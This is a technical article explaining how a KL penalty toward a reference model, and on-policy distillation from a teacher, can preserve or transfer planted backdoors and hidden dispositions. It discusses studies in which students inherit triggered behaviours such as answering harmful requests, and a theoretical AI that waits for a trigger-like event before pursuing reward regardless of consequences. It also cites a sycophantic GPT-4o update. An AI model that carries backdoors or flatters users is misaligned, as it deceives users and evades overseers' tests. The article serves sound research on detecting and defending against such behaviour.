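# How a KL penalty can preserve backdoors and hidden dispositions in a reference model

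## The KL penalty, the reference model and what may be hidden in it

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to fine-tune a language model. The developer rewards good responses and, in many recipes, subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. The penalty preserves what the reference model did well, but it may also preserve unwanted behaviour, such as something that somebody planted in the reference model or a bad tendency that no test revealed.

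### Where the reference comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and generates text by drawing one token after another. Its training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then continued with stray web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

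The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained on human comparisons between responses, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022 with little data by current standards. Lambert counts about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recent recipes use more rounds and far more computation, but most still include these stages.

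The policy is the model being trained. The reference is a frozen model, most often the SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. When the reference is the starting checkpoint, the two models are identical at the first step. Developers mostly choose the reference out of habit, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked the question of which model to use. This question matters to a company that builds on another firm's model, because its reference is then a product of training that the company did not observe.

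### The objective

The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a training prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and r(x, y) is the score of that response. E is the average over training prompts and the policy's responses. The distribution π(·|x) gives the policy's probability for each possible response to x, and π_ref(·|x) gives the reference model's. The penalty is also averaged over training prompts.

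KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from the policy

To estimate the KL divergence, the training program takes a response the policy has written, computes its probability under each model, and subtracts the reference's log probability from the policy's. If the policy gives a response probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The difference can be negative for a single response, but its average over the policy's distribution is never negative and is zero only when the two models' distributions are the same.

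The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. The divergence is averaged over the policy's responses, so the penalty is large when the policy favours responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The prompts x come from the training set, so the penalty doesn't measure how the two models differ on kinds of prompts that the training set lacks.

The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence from the reference counts against reward. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to gain reward. The optimal policy under this trade-off is the reference with its probabilities reweighted toward high-scoring responses. Most developers now fix β at a small value. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to apply the method to language models adjusted β during training. They chose a target divergence and used a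 controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% a step.

Three algorithms come up constantly in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a second learned network to judge whether a response did better than expected, and its implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token.
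- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without that network by comparing several responses to the same prompt, and puts the penalty against the reference directly into the loss.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without any sampling, and the reference enters through the ratio of policy to reference probability for each response in the pair.

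PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current batch of responses. That version is replaced every few steps, so this limit slows the policy's movement but, unlike the KL penalty, doesn't tie it to a fixed reference model.

### Why developers pay for closeness

A reward is nearly always a proxy for what the developer wants. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and it gives high scores to some strange texts. Training that optimizes only the score tends to find them. Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, many special characters, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge and that is already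 known to read well.

Developers use the penalty to keep the policy fluent and to protect against a faulty reward. Both reasons assume that the reference is worth staying near. That is usually a safe assumption for fluency, but nobody has checked more than a sample of the reference's other behavior. The formula has no term for whether a departure from the reference is an improvement, so it penalizes a policy for dropping one of the reference's harmful habits as well as for sliding into gibberish.

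*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) states that with a non-zero penalty, and training run close to its optimum, reducing bad outputs must lower average return (reward minus penalty). However, the paper had to set the penalty coefficient at 10 to show a difference, because results at 0.1 and 1 were essentially the same as with no penalty.

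Not every developer uses a KL penalty. It remains standard when a learned reward model supplies the score, but it has become less common when a mechanical check does, since that reward has fewer faults to guard against. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, finds that in domains such as mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better performance. Lambert says the penalty is disappearing from training recipes for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. One of his examples is the open model GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up learning.

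The same model's training illustrates why the subject still matters when the classic KL penalty is not used. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a last stage of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and training moves its token probabilities toward those of a fixed teacher. The teachers here are checkpoints from earlier stages. On-policy distillation usually minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher, so the teacher is in effect a reference model, and the objective is a KL penalty without a reward term.

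### What a reference may hide

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input pattern, called the trigger, is present. A harmless example would be a coding assistant that names variables sensibly except in files containing the trigger comment "harvest build", where it names them all after fruit.

The attack success rate and the false-trigger rate describe how well a backdoor works. The first is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears, and the second is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. If the assistant produces fruit names in 94 of 100 files that contain the comment, and in 2 of the same 100 files without it, the attack success rate is 94% and the false-trigger rate is 2%. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measure both rates this way in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, with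 one attempt at each of 100 triggered inputs and their 100 clean counterparts.

Other researchers count successes differently. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives the model 32 attempts at each prompt and records a success if the behaviour appears in any of them. A behaviour that appears in 5% of independent attempts would score 5% with one attempt per prompt and about 81% with 32. Comparing attack success rates across papers therefore requires knowing how many attempts each paper allowed.

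A low false-trigger rate makes a backdoor hard to find. Ordinary benchmarks do not contain the trigger, and in the experiments of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a capability evaluation on clean inputs showed no sign of the backdoor. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* that people who get an open model from a third party, or use one through an online interface, often struggle to verify whether it contains hidden conditional behaviour.

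"Hidden disposition" is a wider term than "backdoor". It covers any undesired tendency that ordinary tests do not reveal, whether or not anyone planted it and whether or not it has a trigger. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can arise without an attacker. Lambert recalls that after an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly endorsed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that ranks supportive answers above accurate ones can reinforce such behaviour. Whether sycophancy counts as hidden depends on what the developer chose to test.

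Benign fine-tuning is further training on clean data by a developer who does not know about the backdoor. Trigger exposure is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger. If 5 prompts in 1,000 include the "harvest build" comment, trigger exposure is 0.5%.

### A pull toward the reference, or no signal to change

Suppose a developer uses the fruit-naming assistant as both the starting point and the reference model, and trains it on programming tasks. Afterwards the backdoor still works. The penalty may have restored the behaviour after other training had weakened it, it may merely have failed to remove the behaviour, or it may have had no effect on the outcome.

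Training adjusts a model's weights along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. *Advantage Matching* (2026) splits the gradient of the penalised objective into a reward part and a KL part. The KL part is the pull. For a single token that the policy has written, *iGRPO* (2026) derives it from the estimate of KL divergence common in GRPO:

pull = β · ( π_ref / π − 1 ) · ∇ log π

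Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to that token, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that makes the token more probable. Say that in a file with the comment the reference opens a variable name with a fruit 90% of the time, and that training has brought the policy down to 30%. Each time the policy does write a fruit, the bracket equals 3 − 1 = 2, and the pull makes fruit more likely. Each time it writes a sensible name, which it does 70% of the time against the reference's 10%, the bracket is about −0.86, and the pull makes the sensible name less likely. Both push the policy back toward fruit. (The exact gradient of the divergence has log(π_ref/π) in place of the bracket. That has the same sign, and *GLM-5* uses the same log ratio, with the teacher as reference, as the whole learning signal in its distillation stage.)

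When the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is zero, so the pull is zero everywhere at the first step for a policy that starts as a copy of its reference. The pull can oppose or undo a change, but something else has to move the policy first.

A behaviour can also persist because the reward doesn't discourage it. The unit tests that grade the assistant's code pass whether a variable is called "total" or "mango", so the reward doesn't affect the habit. *ExTra* (2026) proves more generally that, in GRPO, when every sampled response to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward part of the gradient is exactly zero and only the penalty, if there is one, remains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed this in practice on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. On those problems,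 the reward signal vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

The signal can also be missing simply because the behaviour never comes up. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, a response the policy does not sample gets no reward signal of its own. Its probability can still shift as a by-product of training on other responses, because all responses depend on the same weights. If no training file contains the "harvest build" comment, the training program never compares the policy with the reference on such a file, so the penalty does not directly pull the policy towards the reference there either. The fruit names may well survive, but they might have survived just as well with β set to zero.

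A high attack success rate after training is consistent with either explanation. An experimenter can distinguish them by repeating the run without the penalty (β = 0) and comparing the results. A more direct test starts from a policy in which the behaviour is already weak, keeps a reference model in which it is strong, and includes the trigger in the training prompts. If the reward doesn't depend on the behaviour, and the attack success rate rises with the penalty but not without it, the penalty is restoring the behaviour.

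## What the penalty does when the trigger appears in training

When some training prompts contain the trigger, both the reward and the KL penalty apply to the policy's triggered responses. The policy that best balances the two has an exact formula, which shows how much more reward a safe response must receive than a backdoored one before the backdoor becomes rare.

### The optimal policy

For any prompt x, the policy with the highest reward minus penalty is

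π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with calculus. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it by rewriting the objective in terms of π*. Solving the formula for the reward gives

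r(x, y) = β log π*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

Put this into the objective for one prompt and the reference terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a negative KL divergence, so its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when the policy equals π*. Training with the penalty therefore moves the policy toward π*, the reference model reweighted by reward.

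*From Approximation to Emergence* states that as β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. A finite reward can make a backdoored response extremely rare, but can't reduce its probability to exactly zero.

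The formula also applies to agents. *Advantage Matching* shows that a task with many steps has a unique optimal policy of the same form. At each step, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for an action by an exponential factor, which is larger for actions that lead to more reward after subtracting future penalties. *Agentic Monte Carlo* proves the result for whole sequences of actions, so the same formula applies whether a backdoor makes an agent misuse a tool over several steps or changes a single answer.

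### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior (a probability for each possibility before seeing the evidence), multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the result to get the posterior. In the formula, the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

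Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is 1. The optimal policy is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The value of β controls how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with no penalty as an infinite update, which treats the reward as absolute truth, and training with a strong penalty as a modest update.

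Korbak and colleagues present this as an argument for the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, whereas multiplying by the reference keeps the original model's fluency and variety. But this also preserves a backdoor, because the policy departs from the reference's behaviour only as far as the reward justifies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) warns in general terms that using a single reference model can bias training toward its "quirks or deficiencies".

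Some evidence is strong enough to override any prior. Korbak and colleagues mention a rule that assigns zero probability to forbidden texts, such as those containing curse words, and leaves the others in their original proportions. Such a rule would remove a backdoor no matter how likely the behavior was under the reference model, but the developer would have to know what to forbid.

### How large a reward gap removes the backdoor

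Suppose that on triggered prompts the reference misbehaves with probability 0.99 and responds safely with probability 0.01. The safe response earns Δ more reward than the misbehaviour. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for the other cancels Z(x), which leaves the odds of misbehaviour under the optimal policy:

odds = 99 · exp( −Δ / β )

In Bayesian terms, the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of misbehaviour. With β at 0.1 and Δ at 0.2, the evidence favours the safe response by about 7 to 1, so the odds of misbehaviour are still about 13 to 1. With Δ at 1, the evidence favours the safe response by about 22,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the prior. The table gives the probability of misbehaviour for several values of Δ and β.

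| Extra reward for the safe response (Δ) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.0045 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The gap needed for a given result follows from the logarithm of the odds, called the logit: logit p = log( p / (1 − p) ). If the reference misbehaves with probability p, the gap that brings the rate down to ε is

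Δ = β · ( logit p − logit ε )

For p = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 11.5. The developer needs a reward gap of about 1.15 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0115 at β = 0.001, so a very small difference in reward can overcome a weak penalty.

At β = 0.1, a reward that runs from 0 to 1 can't produce a gap of 1.15. Even if it gives every safe response 1 and every misbehaviour 0, the optimal policy still misbehaves on about 0.45% of triggered prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends bounded rewards because they limit how far the policy can move from the original model, but that limit also protects any backdoor the original model has.

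A more reliable backdoor is only slightly harder to remove. If the reference misbehaves with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the safe response is a hundred times rarer, but the required reward gap at β = 0.1 rises only from 1.15 to about 1.61.

When both responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities, so it misbehaves exactly as often as the reference. Lowering β doesn't change this as long as β stays positive, as the top row of the table shows. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) makes this point about the variety of a model's answers. Equal rewards are common when a mechanical check supplies the score. If β is exactly zero, the formula no longer applies. Every policy that earns the maximum reward is then equally good, and the details of training determine which one the developer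 gets.

An average difference in reward can also mislead, because the formula compares individual responses. Take the assistant that names variables after fruit when a file contains the trigger comment. Suppose its fruit-named programs pass their unit tests 60% of the time and its sensibly named ones 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A small β would not remove the habit, though applying the table to the average gap of 0.2 might suggest otherwise. A fruit-named program that passes gets the same reward as a sensibly named one that passes, so the optimal policy mostly writes fruit-named programs that pass. However small β becomes, the odds of fruit names fall only from 99 to about 74, which is a drop in probability from 99% to 98.7%. To remove the habit, the reward has to score the names themselves.

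Δ can also be negative, which means the reward favours the misbehaviour. Training then makes the misbehaviour more frequent than it was in the reference model. This is one way reinforcement learning can amplify a backdoor.

### Why average KL misleads

The penalty is an average over training prompts, and an average says little about a rare trigger.

Removing the backdoor completely means raising the probability of the safe response to a triggered prompt from 0.01 to 1, which adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, to the KL on that prompt. If 1 in 10,000 training prompts contains the trigger, the average KL rises by only 0.00046 nats. A chart of average KL would therefore look almost the same whether or not the policy had kept the backdoor.

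Averaging over all prompts shrinks the penalty for removing the backdoor, but it shrinks the reward gain by the same factor, so removal becomes no more attractive. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, switching from the reference to the optimal policy improves reward minus penalty by about 0.53 on a triggered prompt, or about 0.000053 averaged over all prompts if one in 10,000 contains the trigger. The optimum is the same at any trigger exposure above zero, since the formula treats each prompt separately. At low exposure, however, the developer would struggle to distinguish the improvement from ordinary fluctuations in training.

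A target for average KL allows even more divergence on rare prompts. A policy with an average KL of 0.01 nats could have a KL of up to 100 nats on prompts that make up one ten-thousandth of the data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes it as common to use a controller that adjusts β to hold the average near a target. The ordinary prompts then effectively determine β, which also applies to the triggered ones. If the task pushes the policy far from the reference on ordinary prompts, the controller raises β, which also raises the reward gap needed to remove the backdoor.

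The theoretical paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the largest KL divergence over everything the agent might observe, so rare situations count as much as common ones. This is safer when the reference is trustworthy, but less safe with the backdoored reference in the example, where a limit of one nat on triggered prompts would keep the misbehaviour rate at 64% or more.

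### What closeness to the reference guarantees

Cohen and colleagues describe the usual safety argument for the penalty: if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference, staying close in KL keeps it very unlikely. A general result called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Sort all responses to a prompt into harmful and harmless. Sorting discards detail, so it can't make the two models easier to tell apart. If the reference is harmful with probability p and the policy with probability q, then

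KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≥ q log( q / p ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

*ThinkSafe* (2026) proves the bound by writing the full divergence as the right-hand side plus two terms, one for differences among the harmful responses and one for differences among the harmless ones. Neither term can be negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the full divergence.

The inequality also gives the minimum KL divergence needed to change a model's behaviour. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to mathematics training to show that the KL divergence needed to teach a model to solve a problem reliably grows with the logarithm of one over its current success rate. The same calculation applies to removing a backdoor. The reference responds safely once in 100 attempts, so making the safe response certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln 100, the 4.6 nats found above.

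How tightly the inequality limits harm depends heavily on p. Suppose the reference is harmful once in a million responses to some prompt, and the policy's KL on that prompt is at most 0.1 nats. The policy can then be harmful in at most about 1.2% of its responses, which still limits harm but is about 12,000 times the reference's rate. If the reference is harmful with probability 0.99, the policy can be equally harmful with a KL of zero.

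A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, shows that staying close to the reference can guarantee harm. The harm rates of the policy and the reference can differ by at most the square root of KL/2. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) averages this bound over the training prompts to limit how far fine-tuning can raise the harm rate above the reference's. The same inequality also limits how far training can lower the harm rate. If the KL on a triggered prompt is 0.02 nats, the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other, so if the reference misbehaves 99% of the time, the policy must misbehave at least 89% of the time.

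Averaging over prompts hides this. If the trigger appears in one training prompt in 10,000, a reference that misbehaves only on triggered prompts does so on about 0.01% of all training prompts, and a bound on average KL seems to keep the policy rarely harmful too. But that rate holds only while triggers stay rare. Anyone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt they send, which raises the rate to 99%. *ThinkSafe* states that its own analysis does not establish that closeness on one set of prompts carries over to another.

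A reference that resembles a trustworthy model isn't enough either. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close in KL to the reference, and the reference close to a trusted model, without the policy being close to the trusted model. Suppose the trusted model never misbehaves, and the reference, trained to imitate it, misbehaves 1% of the time. The divergence from the trusted model to the reference is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the trusted model is infinite, because it sometimes does what the trusted model never does.

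They also argue that such a gap can arise without an attacker. Their reference is an idealised predictor trained on the behaviour of trusted people. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about that behaviour, and more weight to simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Observations before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if the event and the reward are simple to describe, the predictor must give the variant appreciable weight. A policy can therefore behave normally until the event, which acts much like a backdoor trigger, and then pursue reward regardless of the consequences, while its KL from the reference stays fairly small.

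The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited simple behaviours that remained possible under its reference model. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and consider current systems too weak to show the full failure.

### The same prior in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model and no explicit KL penalty, but it still contains the reference as a prior, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same optimal policy.

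They solve the formula for the reward, as above, and subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Both answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

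loss = −log σ( β · m ), with m = log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − log[ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The margin m measures how far the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses from the reference's odds. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference, so m is zero for every pair, even for a triggered prompt on which the model favours the misbehaviour by 99 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that DPO has to overcome the reference's odds when the reference prefers the rejected response.

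The two-outcome example also works when preferences replace rewards. If raters choose the safe response 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy misbehaves with probability 0.93, as in the table. If they choose it 73% of the time, the implied gap is 1 and the probability falls to 0.0045. If raters split evenly, perhaps because they don't notice the misbehaviour, the probability stays at 0.99. If every rater always chooses the safe response, no finite gap fits the data. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reference puts no lower limit on the misbehaviour rate.

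The reference also affects how quickly DPO learns. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence on the update is proportional to σ(−βm). This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the margin m grows. Once training has cut misbehaviour from 99% to 50%, m is about 4.6. The weight is then 0.39 at β = 0.1 but only 0.09 at β = 0.5, although the policy still misbehaves on half of the triggered prompts.

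How the developer collects the pairs matters too. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses in a pair come from the reference. If the reference misbehaves 99% of the time on triggered prompts, both responses misbehave in about 98% of triggered pairs, and only about 2% of pairs contain one safe response and one unsafe one. Raters can favour safe behaviour only in these mixed pairs, even if they would recognise it.

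### Where the optimum and real training differ

All of these rates describe the optimal policy, which a real training run may not reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the formula an idealised calculation, since no developer can list and reweight every possible response. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may not be able to represent the optimal policy. They distinguish choosing a target that doesn't capture what people want from failing to reach the target. A backdoor that the reward doesn't penalise is the first kind of failure, because the optimal policy itself misbehaves.

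*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the Bayesian result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It notes that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful way of answering and neglect others that are equally good, which the formula doesn't predict. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation of this narrowing for the case where rewards are either 0 or 1. When β is small, the ideal policy gives correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model and almost never gives incorrect ones. A network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily put nearly all its probability on one correct answer. Training therefore tends toward such narrow policies, and the tendency gets stronger as β shrinks.

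This means a run with a small β may not end at the reference's rate of 0.99 if the backdoor doesn't affect the reward. The policy might settle almost entirely on misbehaviour or almost entirely on the safe response. Misbehaviour seems more likely, because it makes up nearly all of the successful responses the policy produces early on.

A training run may also produce too few safe responses to learn from. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 prompts, 10 of which contain the trigger, and samples eight responses to each. That gives 80 triggered responses. If the policy still behaves like the reference on these prompts, there is about a 45% chance that all 80 are unsafe. Training would then have no safe response to reinforce, however large the reward for one. The trained policy could therefore keep the backdoor intact, even though the optimal policy would almost never misbehave.

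Finally, if the trigger never appears in training, the formula doesn't determine what the policy does when it sees one.

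## The pull measured alone: distillation from a backdoored teacher

The most direct way to measure the pull is to train a clean policy with no reward, only the KL penalty toward a backdoored reference, and include the trigger in some of the training prompts. If the policy acquires the backdoor, the KL penalty must have transferred it. Two research groups ran this experiment in 2026 to study on-policy distillation, in which the policy is the student and the reference is the teacher.

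### The same divergence without a reward

On-policy distillation uses the same KL divergence as penalised fine-tuning but has no reward, so β affects the speed of training but not its end point.

The two methods are also nearly identical in code. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that a "one-line change" turns a program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty into one for distillation, by replacing the reference model with the teacher. Tang (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, used a larger teacher as the reference model in an open training library and made the KL penalty the entire reward.

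Fine-tuning under a KL penalty also amounts to distillation, because it moves the policy toward π*, the reference reweighted by reward. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this equivalence to derive its teacher. When the reward scores safe and backdoored responses to a triggered prompt equally, π* keeps the reference's backdoor, so the policy is like a student with a backdoored teacher.

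*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that distillation is also reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward any chosen model, provided that β is 1 and the reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to that model's. If the chosen model is the student's own clean starting checkpoint, the reward pushes the student toward misbehaviour on triggered prompts and the penalty pulls it back toward clean behaviour. The two balance exactly when the student misbehaves at the teacher's rate.

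Yang and colleagues also vary the weight λ on this reward. The student's optimal log odds of misbehaving are then λ times the teacher's plus (1 − λ) times the starting model's. If the teacher misbehaves on 99% of triggered prompts and the starting model on 1%, the optimal student misbehaves on 50% of them when λ is 0.5 and on 99.9% when λ is 1.25. They find that values above 1 improve mathematics and coding results over ordinary distillation. By this formula, such values would also make an inherited backdoor more reliable than the teacher's.

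### Clean students acquire the backdoor

In the text experiments of Fu and colleagues, each student began as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The teachers misbehaved on at least 85% of triggered inputs and at most 10% of clean ones. The four teacher–student pairs ranged from two models of 3 billion parameters (3B) each to a 32B teacher with an 8B student. The training data was about 10,000 prompts without responses. The student wrote one response to each prompt, the teacher supplied its token probabilities for that response, and training ran for 150 updates.

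The main backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. With a trigger exposure of 0.5%, or about 50 prompts, the students' attack success rate was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the pair. At 2% exposure, the rate passed 60% in several pairs and reached 89.2% in one. At the same exposure, a backdoor that flipped the label in a sentiment task succeeded more than 90% of the time in every pair, and one that made the model talk like a pirate succeeded 69% to 77% of the time.

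Fu and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation is unusual in this respect by comparing it with three offline methods, in which the student learns from responses the teacher wrote in advance. All four methods used 3B models, 2% exposure and the same amount of training.

| Method | Who writes the responses | What the student matches | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
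| On-policy distillation | Student, during training | Teacher's probabilities (KL from student to teacher) | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher, in advance | Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Offline forward KL | Teacher, in advance | Teacher's probabilities (KL from teacher to student) | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher, in advance | Teacher's probabilities (KL from student to teacher) | 53.3% | 16.7% |

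The last method uses the same divergence as on-policy distillation, so the direction of the KL can't explain the 36-point difference between them. The methods differ in that the on-policy student trains on its own responses and keeps writing new ones as it changes. The false-trigger rate for on-policy distillation varied by about 14 points either way, so some of these students also became noticeably more harmful on clean prompts.

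Sequence distillation passed on much of the backdoor here because the training text included some of the teacher's responses to triggered prompts, which displayed the behaviour. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained four students without any examples of their backdoor, which made the model refuse ordinary requests. Students trained on the teacher's responses to general instructions refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, while those trained to match its probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%. The students did see parts of the trigger in ordinary prompts, but the results indicate that the teacher's probabilities carry information that its text lacks.

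### What carries the behaviour

One possible explanation is that the student occasionally writes a harmful answer by chance, and the teacher's high probabilities for that answer reinforce it. Fu and colleagues tested this by removing every harmful response before computing the loss. The attack success rate still rose with exposure, along much the same curve.

This is possible because the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens the student didn't write. Suppose the student begins its answer to a triggered request with "I", as in "I can't help with that". The backdoored teacher might assign a high probability to "Sure" there. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary compares the two models' probabilities for both words, so training on even a refusal pushes the student to give "Sure" a higher probability.

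In a second test, the researchers paired each triggered prompt with a clean one of the same meaning, averaged the teacher's log probabilities for the two, and used that average as the target for both. If the fruit-naming assistant were the teacher and started a variable name with a fruit 90% of the time with the trigger comment and 1% of the time without it, the target would be about 23% in both cases. The student could still learn to write some fruit names, but the comment would not affect how often it did so. In the experiment, misbehaviour on triggered prompts fell substantially, and the difference between the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate came close to zero.

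Another variant kept the size of the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the two prompts but swapped the targets in half of the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some settings the students misbehaved more on clean prompts than on triggered ones. To create a backdoor, the difference therefore has to go in the same direction whenever the trigger appears, however large it is. Fu and colleagues also used this finding to design a defence.

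### Thresholds of exposure

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a companion study by much the same team on models that take images as well as text. The backdoor makes the model refuse to describe an image or answer a question about it. The team trained six teacher–student pairs from three model families and found a sharp threshold in each. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the pairs after 400 training steps, averaged over three runs.

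| Teacher and student | Exposure with no success | Next exposure tested | Following exposure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | Up to 10% | 99.4% success at 12.5% | 99.8% success at 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | Up to 7.5% | 72.8% success at 10% | 98.6% success at 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | Up to 5% | 66.5% success at 7.5% | 99.7% success at 10% |

False-trigger rates in these runs stayed below 2%, and caption quality on clean images hardly changed. The 66.5% average in the last row is misleading because its standard deviation of 57.6 points implies that two of the three runs reached nearly 100% and the third stayed at about zero. Runs with identical settings can therefore end with opposite results near the threshold.

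The threshold also depends on how long training lasts. In an independent study of text models, *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) added between 10 and 100 triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. After eight passes through the data, 10 triggered prompts had almost no effect on students the same size as their teachers. With 30, the attack success rate was 66% for the 3B student and 50% for the 7B student. But when the 3B run continued to sixteen passes, 10 triggered prompts were enough to produce a rate of about 67%. Students smaller than their teachers needed more triggered prompts, and with only 10, their attack success rate stayed near zero for all sixteen passes.

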